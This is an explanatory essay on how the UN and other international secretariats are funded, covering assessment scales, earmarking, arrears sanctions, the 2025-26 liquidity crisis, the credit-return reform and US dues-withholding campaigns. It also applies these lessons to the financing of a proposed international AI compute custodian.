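# How funding shapes international secretariats, and how an AI compute custodian could be financed

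## Who pays for international organisations

International organisations are bodies that states create by treaty to do work they cannot easily do alone, such as running peacekeeping missions or inspecting nuclear plants. They cannot levy taxes, so most rely on payments from their member governments, supplemented by donations from governments, foundations and companies. The best known is the United Nations (UN), which has 193 member states, and many others use its method of dividing costs among members.

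An international organisation has a secretariat and a governing body. The secretariat is the permanent staff and its head, who at the UN is the Secretary-General. The governing body is the assembly, board or council where member states adopt the budget and instruct the secretariat. Political scientists call the states "principals" and the secretariat their "agent". *Follow the Money* (2024), a study of budget talks under environmental treaties, treats the budget as one of the main ways the principals keep control of the agent.

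A single government can use that control to block an entire budget, as Japan did in Madrid in September 2007, at a conference of the parties to the UN's convention on desertification. Delegates had drafted a 5% increase, but Japan wanted none, and its representative refused the draft on instructions from his capital. Because the convention's decisions need consensus, no budget could pass. Without one, the secretariat could not pay its staff or organise the next meeting, so the parties had to hold an extra one-day conference in New York before the end of the year. They settled on a 4% rise, with Spain covering €185,000 of it.

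### From proposal to bill

The UN's regular budget pays for its core work, including political affairs, human rights and international law. Peacekeeping has a separate budget with separate rates. Secretary-General António Guterres first planned to ask for a regular budget of $3.715 billion for 2026. By October 2025 he had cut the request to $3.238 billion, about 15% below the 2025 budget, according to Global Issues' *UN faces ‘race to bankruptcy’ as Guterres unveils sharply reduced 2026 budget* (2025).

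He presented it to the Fifth Committee, where the General Assembly's members negotiate financial and administrative matters. The UN's Controller told delegates that the Secretariat had put the whole budget together in less than six weeks and then answered thousands of questions from member states and oversight bodies (Mishra, 2025, *General Assembly approves $3.45 billion UN regular budget for 2026*). At the end of December the committee agreed by consensus and the Assembly adopted a budget of $3.45 billion. That was $212 million more than Guterres had asked for in October, but the Secretariat still had to abolish 2,900 posts from 1 January.

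UN members usually decide the budget by consensus. If they vote, approval requires two-thirds of those present, and each country has one vote, according to the Congressional Research Service's *United Nations Issues*. A government that pays a fifth of the budget therefore has the same formal say over it as one that pays a hundred-thousandth. This mismatch between paying and voting explains much of what large payers do with their money.

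The Secretary-General bills each member in January, and payment is due within 30 days. ISHR, a human rights group that follows UN budgets, notes that only a minority of members pay on time. For 2026 the deadline was 8 February, and 55 members had paid in full by then, according to the UN Committee on Contributions' *Contributions received for 2026 for the United Nations Regular Budget* (2026).

### How the UN divides the bill

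These bills are called assessed contributions. Each member state must by law pay a percentage of an agreed budget, and a table called the scale of assessments fixes that percentage. The scale is based on capacity to pay, and the Assembly renegotiates it every three years. The current scale, for 2025 to 2027, is in the UN General Assembly's *Scale of assessments for the apportionment of the expenses* (2024).

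The calculation starts from each country's share of world income. It uses gross national income, the total that a country's residents earn in a year, normally converted at market exchange rates. It averages results over three years and over six to limit the effect of a single boom or slump. Developing countries with foreign debt may deduct part of it from their income. Countries whose income per head is below the members' average get a further discount, equal to 80% of the gap. If a country's income per head is half the average, the gap is 50%, the discount is 40%, and the formula counts only 60% of the country's income. Richer members make up the difference, since the shares must add up to 100%.

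Fixed limits then override the calculated shares. No member pays less than 0.001%, and 28 countries, including Belize and Vanuatu, pay that minimum. The least developed countries, a UN category for the poorest, pay at most 0.01%. No member pays more than 22%, a ceiling that ISHR says is meant to prevent over-reliance on a single state. The United States, the only member at the ceiling, secured it in 2000 after years of withholding dues.

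The United States pays the ceiling rate of 22%, China 20.004%, Japan 6.930%, Germany 5.692% and the United Kingdom 3.991%. Together, these five governments owe almost 59% of the regular budget. China's rate was 15.25% in the previous scale, and another rise of that size would take it past 22%. The ceiling would then limit the shares of two countries, and the other members would have to pay the difference.

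Japan paid its 2026 bill of $221.9 million on 20 May. The UN Committee on Contributions lists this as a net assessment, meaning the amount due after deductions. It is about 7% less than Japan's 6.930% share of the $3.45 billion budget, which would be $239.1 million. The bills of China, Germany and the United Kingdom are also about 7% below their percentage shares. At the other end of the scale, Bhutan owed $31,815 and paid on 30 January.

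### Gifts, with and without instructions

A voluntary contribution is money that a state or private donor gives by choice, beyond any dues. The children's fund UNICEF, the UN Development Programme and the World Food Programme depend entirely on voluntary contributions, according to *Follow the Money*. Their governing bodies can adopt a programme, but staff do not know from year to year whether donors will pay for it, and have to spend time persuading them. Voluntary contributions also allow donors other than states to fund the UN. Baumann and Weinlich (2021), in *Funding the UN*, found that private donors and non-governmental organisations supplied 13% of the funding of the UN's development and humanitarian bodies in 2017. States' share fell from more than 90% in 1982 to 74% in 2017.

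The most important feature of a gift is whether the donor specifies how it must be spent. Flexible funding, or core funding, is money the organisation may spend on any part of its approved programme. Assessed dues and gifts to the general budget are both flexible. For example, Spain's €185,000 for the desertification convention went towards the general budget that the parties had just adopted, so the parties, not Spain, had decided what the money was for.

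An earmarked contribution, by contrast, may go only to the purpose, place or project that the donor names. South Korea earmarked its 2025 gift of 271,000 Swiss francs to the World Trade Organization (WTO). Of this, 145,000 francs went to a trust fund that helps poorer countries build expertise in trade, and 126,000 went to the Chairs Programme (Bahamas Trade Info, *Korea contributes to WTO Global Trust Fund and WTO Chairs Programme*, 2026). If Korea had not earmarked the money, the WTO could have spent it on anything its members had approved.

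Nobody would worry about a gift of that size, but large amounts of earmarked money are a problem because they bypass the governing body. The donor and the secretariat agree on what the money will pay for, and the other members have no vote. Earmarks vary in how restrictive they are. A donor may contribute to a fund for a broad theme, shared with other donors, or may pay for one project in one country, which the UN regards as the most restrictive form.

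Baumann and Weinlich give several reasons why donors like earmarking, including the wish to show voters concrete results. Another is that governments get more votes in a development bank when they contribute more core money, but get no extra votes for doing so at the UN. Earmarking is therefore often the only way for a large UN donor to feel that it controls what its money does.

### The penalty for not paying

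Assessed dues are a legal obligation, but very little happens to a state that doesn't pay them. Under Article 19 of the UN Charter, a member "shall have no vote in the General Assembly" once its arrears (overdue dues) equal or exceed "the amount of the contributions due from it for the preceding two full years". The Assembly may still let the member vote if it accepts that the failure to pay is due to conditions beyond the member's control. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear plants to check that states are not diverting material to weapons, has almost the same rule in Article XIX of its Statute. Its rule is a little stricter because the defaulter loses its vote in the whole agency, not just in the assembly of all members.

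Members whose arrears fall short of that two-year line face no penalty for paying late, as NYU Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Liquidity Crisis* (2024) points out. Penalties are no stronger because the governments that owe a secretariat money also write its rules and give it instructions. No secretariat can seize a government's assets. In the resolution that set the current scale, the UN General Assembly could only urge members to pay "in full, on time and without imposing conditions". The UN can expel a member that persistently violates the Charter's principles, but only on the recommendation of the Security Council, where the United States and the other four permanent members each have a veto.

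Venezuela's case suggests that the threat of losing a vote does not always make a state pay. In January 2026 it owed $38 million, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), and had lost its vote. That debt is about sixteen years of dues at Venezuela's present rate of 0.069%. A government that cannot pay, or does not much care about the Assembly, can live with the sanction.

The American case is somewhat more encouraging. In *Is the U.S. at risk of losing its vote at the UN?* (casquebleu, 2025), former UN official Eugene Chen calculated that the United States owed about $3.9 billion, between one and two years' dues, and expected it to reach the two-year threshold for losing its vote in 2027 or 2028. In August 2026, as Guterres warned of "imminent financial collapse", the US administration told Congress that it would pay $725 million, less than a fifth of the debt (KSL, *US plans $725 million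 payment towards its large UN debt*). After the money arrived in September, a UN spokesman said that the United States was no longer at risk of losing its vote in 2027, although it still owed the regular budget $1.312 billion, as the Thai news site RYT9 (2026) reported.

Washington did not immediately explain the payment, so the motive is a guess. But the sequence fits a government that pays only what it must to keep its vote. If so, Article 19 limits the debt without clearing it, and a large member can stay almost two years behind indefinitely. The sanction also leaves a great power with what it values most since, as Chen points out, a state that loses its vote in the Assembly keeps its vote and veto in the Security Council.

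### Starving and steering

A government that supplies a large share of an organisation's money can weaken the organisation by paying late, paying less or leaving. It can also change its work by attaching conditions or purposes to the money. Neither costs a rich state much. The UN's regular budget for 2026 is about 7% of the US State Department's, based on figures in Human Rights Watch's *The UN Funding Crisis and Human Rights Work* (2026).

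Lack of money and donor control over spending are separate problems, and an organisation can have one without the other. Taken together, the UN's development and humanitarian bodies more than doubled their income in the fifteen years to 2017, when it reached $33.6 billion. But Baumann and Weinlich found that earmarked money grew much faster than core money over that period, and that by 2017 donors had tied 79% of the total to specific purposes. They also describe the opposite problem, in which a change of government in one donor country leaves an agency suddenly short of money, as happened to the UN's population fund and to UNESCO, its education and culture agency.

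Funding that protects an organisation from donor control may not protect it from the loss of a major contributor. Members can't easily use assessed dues to steer the work, since the governing body decides how to spend them, but the organisation is badly exposed if one member owes 22% of the dues and stops paying. With many small earmarked gifts, no single donor could do much damage by leaving, but every donor would have some influence over the work.

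In practice the two also overlap. Some refusals to pay are attempts to steer the organisation. According to KSL, the American arrears include $153.4 million in what the US government calls "policy-based withholdings", of which $10.6 million was meant for the UN Human Rights Council. A secretariat that is short of dues also has a strong reason to accept gifts with conditions attached, and member states know this. *Follow the Money* reports that when the UN's scientific panels on climate and on biodiversity ran short of money, governments eventually covered the shortfall because the alternative was to cede some control to unconventional funders with their own requirements.

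Both dangers would be unusually serious for a compute custodian, a proposed international body whose approval a developer would need before using the huge collections of specialised chips on which companies train and run the most advanced AI models. The custodian would be useful only if it could refuse applicants, and those it would have to refuse are the states and companies best able to fund it. If it used the UN's scale, the United States and China, home to the leading AI developers, would owe 42% of its dues between them. If it then turned down a project that Washington or Beijing badly wanted, a fifth of its income might not arrive the following year, and under a rule like Article 19 the defaulter would keep its vote until it was two years behind. A company could exert pressure without withholding anything, by offering to pay for more reviewers so that applications moved faster. The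 custodian would then depend on that company for part of its payroll while reviewing its next request.

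## What happens when dues arrive late or not at all

An organisation that loses a fifth of its dues can carry on for a while, but how long depends on its savings. When the General Assembly approves a budget, it only gives permission to spend, and the cash arrives when each government pays. Salaries fall due every month, and a regular budget of $3.45 billion averages just under $290 million a month. But Pollard (2025), then the UN's head of management, reported in her briefing *The United Nations Financial Situation* that receipts vary so much from month to month that programmes do not get their money on time.

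By 1 July 2026 the UN had collected 56% of that year's dues, according to PassBlue's *‘We’ve Prevented a Crash,’ Says UN Controller About the Organization’s Cash Woes* (2026). That covers less than seven months of budgeted spending, so without savings or further payments the UN would have run out of money before the end of July.

Most members pay in the end. By 13 July 2026, 120 of the 193 had paid in full, although JURIST's *HRW report says UN funding crisis from unpaid dues puts human rights* (2026) reports that 65 of them were at least 30 days late. UN News (2025) reported that only 145 had paid in full with less than five weeks of 2025 left.

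China's late payments matter most. It finished paying its 2025 dues on 29 October. *The UN Cut 2,900 Jobs* (Navarro, 2026) reports that in April 2026 China still owed $429 million of its 2026 dues. That is far more than the UN's main reserve fund holds, so a government that pays in full by the end of the year can still empty the reserves before then. JURIST attributes the delays largely to Beijing's wish for control over UN affairs. That may be right, but the payment dates alone aren't enough to tell.

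### What the UN has in reserve

When dues arrive late, the UN has little saved to cover its bills, and it does not borrow commercially as a business usually could. In 2001 its finance chief said it had "no reserves, no capital and no borrowing capacity", though he also expected unpaid dues to fall by two-thirds (UN News, 2001).

The UN now has three pots of money to draw on, and in the autumn of 2025 it used all of them. According to Navarro, a financial controller, the Secretariat first took $250 million from the Working Capital Fund, its main reserve, to meet the September payroll. It then took $226.9 million from a special account and $130 million from closed international tribunals that still held cash. Pollard had told the Fifth Committee that the tribunals' money was the "last liquidity buffer", as recorded by UN Press, the UN's meetings service.

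Together the three loans came to $607 million, or about two months' spending. The regular budget has to repay them out of later dues, so a year of late or unpaid dues leaves less in reserve for the next.

Member states can enlarge the reserves. In 2022 the UN General Assembly moved $100 million of unspent money into the Working Capital Fund instead of returning it to members, but it called the step exceptional and said it set no precedent. That transfer seems to account for two-fifths of the fund, which stood at $250 million in 2025.

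### How long reserves last

A simple formula gives a sense of the danger. Let R be an organisation's reserves as a fraction of its yearly spending, and let s be the share of its yearly dues that does not arrive. If it goes on spending its full budget, it falls short by s every year, and its reserves last for T years:

T = R / s

The table shows this for two cases. In the first, a member that owes 22% of dues stops paying, as the United States did in 2025. In the second, the United States and China both stop, which removes 42%.

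| Reserves as a share of yearly spending (R) | 22% unpaid | 42% unpaid |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07 (the Working Capital Fund alone) | 4 months | 2 months |
| 0.1 | 5 months | 3 months |
| 0.18 (all three UN pots) | 10 months | 5 months |
| 0.5 | 2.3 years | 1.2 years |

Among other simplifications, the formula assumes that the reserves are full at the start and that all other members pay steadily through the year. The money runs out sooner if other members pay late, and lasts longer if the organisation cuts its spending.

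Even so, the estimate comes fairly close for 2025. Arab News' *US pays about $160m of the nearly $4 billion it owes* (2026) reports that the Trump administration paid the UN nothing in 2025. The three pots were worth about 16% of that year's larger budget, which gives a survival time of about nine months. The Secretariat needed its first loan in September and had nearly run out of cash by December. Some of that agreement is luck, because the Secretariat made its cash last longer by holding back spending, while China's late payment made it run short sooner.

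### The rule on unspent money

Until 2026, holding back spending to cope with a cash shortage led to another shortage later. Under a rule about 75 years old, the UN treated any part of the Assembly-approved budget that it had not spent as money left over, and credited it to members against future bills, whether it had saved the money or never received it.

Suppose the budget is 100 and members fail to pay 20. The UN has 80, so it spends 80. Its accounts now show 20 "unspent". It credits that 20 to the members, so it bills them only 80 for the following year.

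The problem grows if the same thing happens again. Suppose one member owes a fifth of every bill and never pays. In the second year, the UN bills its members for 80 and collects 64. It has now spent 36 less than its approved budget of 100, so in the third year it bills 64 and collects about 51. Its income falls by a fifth each year, even though the Assembly has approved the same programme every time and every other member has paid in full.

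This example simplifies the timing. The UN issues credits only after it closes its accounts, so credits from the peacekeeping year that ended in June 2025, for example, were due to reduce the bills of July 2026. The UN's income also falls less steeply than in the example, because the UN has some reserves and sometimes collects old debts. But the mechanism is the same, and the UN's Board of Auditors called it a "potentially dangerous spiral", according to Camelli's *How the Revised UN Credit-Return Methodology Works*.

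Members in debt received credits too, because the UN divided the total according to the scale of assessments. In the first year of the example, the member that had paid nothing would have its debt reduced by 4 of the 20. The members that had paid would get the other 16, in effect a refund for work the UN had been unable to do.

Navarro cites an estimate from New York University's Center on International Cooperation that credits would total nearly $300 million in 2026, close to a tenth of the regular budget.

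### The cash crisis of 2025 and 2026

Congressional Research Service's *The United States and United Nations Reform* (2026) dates the cash shortages to at least 2019, before the second Trump administration. On Pollard's chart, 2022 is the only year in which the Secretariat did not need to conserve cash. The loss of the whole American contribution in 2025 made the shortages much worse. By 30 September the United States owed about $1.5 billion. In October Guterres asked peacekeeping missions to cut spending by 15% and send home a quarter of their soldiers and police.

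On 1 January 2026 the Secretariat abolished the 2,900 posts that the new budget no longer covered. The budget cut staffing by nearly 19%, according to UN Press' *General Assembly Adopts $3.45 Billion United Nations Budget for 2026*. The Congressional Research Service reported that more than 1,000 staff departures were being processed at the time, so many of the abolished posts were presumably empty.

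These cuts could do little about unpaid dues. When the Assembly cuts the budget, every member's bill falls in proportion, so a member that owes 22% of the budget and pays nothing still leaves 22% uncovered. In the formula, s stays the same. R rises slightly because the same reserves cover a little more of a smaller budget, but a 7% cut from one year to the next hardly changes the result. Navarro accepts that the UN has duplicated work and too much bureaucracy, but he objects to calling hiring freezes, postponed programmes and emergency loans reform, because he sees them as signs of insolvency.

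At the end of January, Guterres wrote to all 193 members to warn of financial collapse. He said cash for the regular budget could run out by July unless members paid their dues or changed the UN's financial rules. At the time, the United States owed the regular budget $2.196 billion, including $767 million for 2026, according to Newsday. In February it paid about $160 million.

Reports from these months differ on the United States' share of the unpaid dues. The Congressional Research Service calculated that the country owed 73% of all unpaid regular-budget dues at the end of April, while UN officials attributed 95% of the arrears to it. The first figure probably includes dues for the current year, which many governments had yet to pay in April, and the second probably covers only debts from earlier years, when few governments besides the United States had left much unpaid.

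On 1 July the UN's controller, Chandramouli Ramanathan, said that the regular budget did not have enough cash to last beyond August, according to Xinhua's *UN reform of budget rule is not a fix* (2026). He was counting on payments from the two largest contributors. China still owed $428 million, and he expected it to pay in two instalments, one in September and the other by the end of the year.

### What the Assembly changed on 30 June

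The day before Ramanathan spoke, the Assembly changed the rule on unspent money. The Fifth Committee agreed on the new text by consensus, according to UN Press' *Fifth Committee Approves Landmark Decision to Ease UN’s Chronic Liquidity Crisis*.

The UN still calculates the gap between its budget and its spending in the same way, but it now returns only the part it holds in cash. Suppose the budget is again 100, members pay 90, and the UN spends 85. The gap is 15, of which the UN holds 5 in cash. It credits that 5 to members, applying the credit to old debts where a member has any. Under the UN General Assembly's *Credit-return methodology* (2026), it records the 10 that members have not paid in memorandum accounts until the money comes in. In the earlier example, where the UN received 80 and spent all of it, it would return nothing and bill the full 100 the next year.

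Without the change, the UN would have returned about $225 million of peacekeeping money in July 2026, $420 million from the regular budget in January 2027, and $900 million of peacekeeping money in July 2027, according to Xinhua's account of the controller's figures. The January return alone would have been about an eighth of the 2026 regular budget. Ramanathan now expects to return about $320 million over the twelve months instead of $1.5 billion. He said the old rule, combined with earlier cuts, would have left some peacekeeping missions with 60% to 65% of their original budgets.

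The new method is a four-year trial. Xinhua gives July 2027 as its starting date, but the resolution applies it from the peacekeeping bills of July 2026. The Assembly has to decide at its 83rd session, which opens in 2028, whether to keep the method, so a government that dislikes it can simply wait for that decision.

The reform also does not penalise members for not paying. Camelli describes its aim as operational and notes that every member keeps the right to its full share of any credit. Russia secured some recognition for states that say they cannot pay because sanctions block their bank transfers. The UN will record those cases separately.

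The UN also cannot count on rebuilding its savings when a large debtor finally pays. Each year it must compare everything it has received, including payments of old debts, with that year's total bill and return any excess. If a debtor paid all its arrears at once, the money could fill a gap left by others that year, but the UN would need another exception like the one in 2022 to save the rest.

Ramanathan compared the UN to a boat that could now reach the coast but was not strong enough to keep sailing. Eugene Chen, the former UN official, told PassBlue more bluntly that the United States had adopted "a la carte financing" and that the UN needed a way to work around this without rewarding members that break their obligations. The resolution was worth passing because it stops the UN from paying out money it never had, but it brings in no new money.

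### The American payment and the vote

China completed its dues for the year on 1 September. RYT9 reports the payment as $641.4 million, which is about China's whole bill for 2026, so the figure probably includes earlier payments. The United States paid $102 million for peacekeeping on 11 September and $725 million for the regular budget on 15 September. AP (2026) reported that it had told Congress in August that it would pay slightly more, $850 million in all, including $125 million for peacekeeping operations in Haiti and the Democratic Republic of Congo.

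The $725 million covers about two and a half months of the regular budget. Ronny Patz, a UN finance expert at the German think tank IDOS, had said beforehand that a large payment would get the UN through the year, but still with "zero reserves" (The Jerusalem Post, *US plans $725 million payment towards large UN debt*).

On 30 September the United States still owed $4.26 billion, of which $1.31 billion was for the regular budget and $2.95 billion for peacekeeping, according to the Congressional Research Service. Its two regular-budget payments in 2026 came to about $885 million. That covered its $767 million bill for the year and reduced the older debt by only about $118 million, from $1.43 billion to $1.31 billion. In October India's delegate told the Fifth Committee that one member still owed more than 90% of the arrears, according to The New Indian Express' *India voices concern over UN's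 liquidity situation in 2026* (2026).

The US government puts its debt to the UN much lower than the UN does, according to a Reuters report in the Jerusalem Post, which gives no American figure. Some of the dispute is about peacekeeping dues, because US law has capped the American share at 25% since 1994, while the UN currently charges 26.15%. On a peacekeeping budget of $5.1 billion, that difference adds almost $60 million a year to the debt in the UN's books. Timing also matters, because the American budget year starts in October and the United States has paid some of its dues up to a year late since the Reagan administration withheld money in the 1980s, according to the Congressional Research Service. Washington may expect to pay in the autumn a bill that the UN considers overdue in February.

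Chen had expected the United States to lose its vote in January 2027, but the September payment removed that risk for the year. The administration may have had other reasons to pay. According to the Congressional Research Service, it had reportedly told other members in April that it would pay a "significant" part of its dues if Guterres changed the pension system and cut more senior posts. Trump was also due to address the Assembly later in September.

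If the United States made its September payment to keep its vote, the sanction does bring in money, because a debtor close to the two-year threshold has to pay roughly as much each year as the UN bills it. The payment delayed the risk of losing the vote by about a year. If the United States pays nothing in 2027 and its bill stays about the same, its regular-budget debt will be back above $2 billion by the end of that year, close to its level before the payment.

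The sanction takes too long to work. The UN would need reserves equal to 44% of its yearly spending, or about $1.5 billion, to go two years without dues from the United States, which owes 22% of the budget, and not cut its programme. That is two and a half times what it borrowed from its three pots in 2025. Even if those pots were full, they would cover the missing dues for only about ten months. The United States can therefore run the UN out of cash more than a year before it risks losing its vote, and the Secretariat has to start cutting long before then.

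## Withholding dues to change an organisation's rules

Because the UN runs out of cash long before a large debtor loses its vote, the debtor has time to bargain. It demands a change, such as a new way of adopting the organisation's budget, and stops paying some or all of its dues. The secretariat freezes hiring and cuts programmes. The other members must make up the money, accept a smaller organisation or give way. If they give way, the debtor resumes payment and, in principle, clears its debt.

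A threat to withhold dues is most credible when the other members cannot easily replace the money. A domestic law that forbids payment also helps, because the government's diplomats can then truthfully say that the decision is not theirs. But they also cannot promise that their legislature will pay once it has what it wanted, so the other members have to weigh a concession against money that may never arrive. Some laws, like those that later cut off UNESCO, leave very little to negotiate.

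A government that withholds its dues saves money at first, but its debt keeps growing and it gets closer to losing its vote. Withholding also annoys allies who pay on time and gives other governments an excuse to withhold too.

### The Soviet and French refusal to pay for peacekeeping

The UN's first major dispute over unpaid dues was about particular spending that some members thought unlawful. The Soviet Union refused to pay for the troops the UN sent to the Middle East in 1956 and to the Congo in 1960, and France refused to pay for those in the Congo. The main legal argument for refusing was that military operations were a matter for the Security Council, where both countries had a veto, and that the General Assembly could not bill members for them.

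The Assembly asked the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, for an opinion. In *Certain Expenses of the United Nations* (1962), the judges held by nine votes to five that members had to pay. Article 17 of the Charter says that members shall bear "the expenses of the Organization" as the Assembly divides them, and the judges saw no reason to read this as covering only administrative costs. They found that the Security Council's responsibility for peace was "primary", which left the Assembly a role. They also presumed that spending was valid if it served one of the UN's purposes. Once the Assembly had divided up an expense, each member was obliged to pay its part.

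The opinion was advisory, so it could not force anyone to pay. The Assembly accepted it in December 1962, but the two largest debtors still refused. By 1964 the Soviet Union was two years behind, and the United States wanted the Assembly to take away the Soviet vote under Article 19.

The members avoided the question by not voting on anything. When the Assembly met in December 1964, Secretary-General U Thant announced a truce under which the Assembly would deal only with business that nobody objected to. In return, the United States put off its formal demand, according to Time's *United Nations in Limbo*. A speaker told delegates that all members wanted to avoid a confrontation over Article 19, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Nineteenth Session Official Records*. The Assembly did not meet between 18 February and 1 September 1965. It then agreed, again without a formal vote,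 to spare the Soviet Union, France and about a dozen other countries the penalty, as NZPA-Reuter's *Non-Paying U.N. Members Absolved* reported.

In 1965 the United States gave up trying to enforce UN members' duty to pay. Its ambassador, Arthur Goldberg, told the UN that if other members could make exceptions to that duty, the United States reserved the same option where it had "strong and compelling reasons". He added, "There can be no double standard among the members of the organization." American defenders of withholding dues have relied on this speech ever since.

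### The Kassebaum amendment

Twenty years later the United States was the one refusing to pay, this time to change how the UN made decisions. Bite (1995) told Congress in *U.N. Regular Budget Funding* that most large payers had voted against the UN's budgets or abstained in the late 1970s and early 1980s, but the budgets had passed anyway. The regular budget nearly tripled in ten years, before adjusting for inflation and exchange rates.

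In August 1985 Congress passed an amendment by Nancy Kassebaum, a Republican senator from Kansas. Section 143 of U.S. Congress' *Public Law 99-93* (1985) required the Secretary of State to seek voting rights "proportionate to the contribution" of each member on budget matters, at the UN and its specialised agencies. Until an organisation adopted such voting rights, the United States could pay no more than 20% of that organisation's budget. The limit took effect in October 1986, at the start of the American fiscal year 1987. The American share was then 25%, so the cap withheld a fifth of the country's dues.

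The UN could not meet this demand without amending Article 18 of its Charter, which gives each member of the General Assembly one vote. An amendment needs the support of two-thirds of the members and then ratification by two-thirds, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. In 1985 two-thirds meant 106 of 159 governments, most of which paid very little and would have been voting to reduce their own power. In *Enhancing UN performance*, published in The Christian Science Monitor, Peter Fromuth of the UN Association of the United States also pointed out that the law required no spending cuts or management changes, so the UN could have made all the savings Congress wanted and still not have met the condition.

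In practice the demand was negotiable. Kassebaum later indicated that she would accept a budget committee on which the large contributors had strong influence, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Officials Cheer Adoption of Fiscal Reform by United Nations*. Such a committee could be set up without amending the Charter.

By December 1986 the United States had withheld $110 million of its $210 million assessment for the year. The newspaper attributed most of this to Kassebaum's amendment, but the amendment withheld only a fifth of the assessment, or $42 million. Other laws presumably accounted for the rest. One held back the American share of the salaries that Soviet staff were thought to hand over to Moscow. Another cut federal spending across the board to reduce the deficit, and no UN reform could have restored the money lost that way.

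### What Resolution 41/213 changed

In December 1985, four months after Congress acted, the Assembly set up a panel of eighteen government experts to review the UN's administration. The panel's report led to Resolution 41/213, which the Assembly adopted without a vote on 19 December 1986. President Reagan had written personally to heads of government who resisted it.

The resolution did not give large payers extra votes. Its text, which the UN's commission for Latin America (ECLAC) reprinted in *Selected Resolutions Concerning the Review of the Efficiency* (1987), called it desirable for the Fifth Committee to keep seeking the "broadest possible agreement" before it sent budget recommendations to the Assembly. Under the resolution, a smaller body, the Committee for Programme and Coordination, was to keep deciding by consensus when it reviewed the budget. The UN's lawyer confirmed that none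 of this affected Article 18. According to the UN's own legal history of the period, "broadest possible agreement" meant consensus, and the drafters needed the understatement for the lawyers to accept the wording.

Under consensus any member can hold up a budget by objecting, so a large payer has in effect a veto. This gave the United States more blocking power than Kassebaum's original proposal would have given it. If the Assembly had weighted votes by dues and kept its two-thirds rule, a country with 25% of the votes would have needed allies with more than 8% to stop a budget. But small members have the same power to object, and the American ambassador, Vernon Walters, called the arrangement a "two-way veto". If consensus fails, the Assembly can still vote, and the large payers will probably lose.

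Two other changes limited spending earlier in the process. The Secretary-General had to submit an outline of each two-year budget a year in advance, including its total size. A contingency fund had to cover most new tasks that members added later. The Assembly set it at 0.75% of the budget, or $15 million, for 1990–1991. Anything beyond that had to wait or replace other work. The fund did not limit extra costs from inflation, exchange rates or peace and security, which the UN's history calls "a big loophole".

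The experts had also recommended cutting regular-budget posts by 15% in three years, and the most senior posts by 25%. The Assembly kept these percentages as targets but asked the Secretary-General to apply them flexibly. In 1988 he planned a 12.1% reduction by the end of 1989.

The veto had its first serious test in 1993, when the Secretary-General asked for the budget to grow by 1% above inflation. The United States and most other large payers refused to consider it, and the Assembly cut the proposed budget from $2.749 billion to $2.58 billion. Bite adds that many developing countries had wanted more money for social and economic work, but the donors' preference for peacekeeping, humanitarian affairs and human rights prevailed.

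### American payments after the deal

The large payers soon stopped voting against the budget, but the American debt kept growing. The votes in the table come from the UN's history and the debts from Bite.

| December | Assembly vote on the budget (for, against, abstaining) | US debt to the regular budget |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 125, 12, 10 | $85.5 million |
| 1986 | 122, 13, 10 | $147.0 million |
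| 1987 | 146, 1, 3 | $252.8 million |
| 1988 | adopted without a vote | $307.7 million |

The debt peaked at $365.1 million at the end of 1989, three years after the resolution. By the end of 1993 it had fallen to $232.7 million, still well above its level when the Assembly made the concession. Washington meant to pay some of the year-end debt a few months later, but that delay cannot explain such a large increase.

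When the resolution passed, Walters and his colleagues were careful to promise only that the administration would ask Congress for the missing $110 million, and said that the decision was up to Congress. The United States paid $10 million towards its 1987 dues on 12 November that year and another $90 million on 3 December. Two weeks later, the Assembly voted to enlarge the Committee for Programme and Coordination from 21 members to 34, which diluted the large payers' influence on it. Lichenstein (1988), in *U.S. Leverage at the U.N.*, concluded that reform had stopped as soon as the money returned, and that the United States should have held out for permanent changes.

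Lichenstein, who had served at the American mission to the UN, made that judgment too early. He wrote in June 1988, six months before the Assembly adopted a budget without a vote. But the episode shows why each side distrusted the other. Washington feared that the majority would break the deal after being paid, and the majority had made substantial concessions for money that mostly did not come.

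Congress also kept changing its conditions. In December 1987 it amended the limit and, in the same law, called on the UN to keep its hiring freeze. The Secretary-General was considering 156 exceptions to the freeze, two-thirds of them for Soviet-bloc staff. In 1990 Congress acknowledged the UN's progress on its budget procedures. It still kept the limit until the president reported on those procedures, on staff cuts and on the Soviet practice of lending staff to the UN on short contracts, according to the United States Code's *Authorization of appropriations; payment of expenses* (2009). Congress repealed Kassebaum's amendment in 1991. A 1994 successor lets the president withhold 20% of American dues if the UN abandons consensus budgeting.

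### The peacekeeping cap and the Helms-Biden law

From October 1995, the 1994 law that contained this provision also barred the United States from paying more than 25% of UN peacekeeping costs. The UN was charging it more than 30%, and the General Assembly kept billing at that rate because it had not agreed to the lower one. The unpaid difference began adding to the American debt, and still does.

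The same law withheld part of the regular dues until the UN had an independent inspector general. The Assembly created such an office in July 1994, three months after the law passed. This demand was much easier to grant than weighted voting because it needed only an ordinary resolution and took no power from small members.

By the late 1990s the United States owed the UN more than $1 billion by the UN's count. In November 1999 Congress passed a law, named after the Republican senator Jesse Helms and the Democratic senator Joseph Biden, that offered $926 million in three stages. The United States would pay $819 million and cancel $107 million that the UN owed it.

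The first $100 million depended mainly on assurances about American sovereignty, such as that the UN was not taxing Americans. The next $582 million, which included the cancelled debt, required the Assembly to lower the ceiling on regular dues from 25% to 22% and the American peacekeeping rate to 25%. The last $244 million depended on further reforms, many of them at specialised agencies. The United States was also close to losing its vote, and its payments at the end of 1999 prevented that.

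In December 2000 the Assembly agreed to the 22% ceiling. It also lowered the peacekeeping rate for the United States, its largest debtor, but only to about 28% at first. Other governments had already planned their spending for 2001 and did not want to cover the difference at once, so Ted Turner, the founder of CNN, gave $34 million to cover it for the first year. This was about 3% of the UN's yearly bill, which was then a little over $1 billion.

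Congress had not got the 25% peacekeeping rate it had asked for, but it changed its condition and released the $582 million in October 2001, a few weeks after the attacks of 11 September. A law of September 2002 cleared the way for the last stage of payment. It also permanently barred the State Department from paying more than 22% of the regular budget, a limit recorded in the United States Code.

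Helms-Biden came closer than Kassebaum's amendment to a completed bargain. It set out sums and conditions in advance, the UN met the main condition, and the United States paid most of the money, though late. With a regular budget of $3.45 billion, the cut of three percentage points in the US share saves the United States about $104 million a year, which other members have to pay.

The deal also made the UN slightly less exposed to its largest payer. The three reserves it drew on in 2025 would cover missing American dues for about ten months at a 22% share, but for less than nine at 25%. But laws from 1999 and 2002 required American diplomats to keep insisting that the UN return any unspent contributions, which makes it harder for the UN to build up savings.

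### What might have happened anyway

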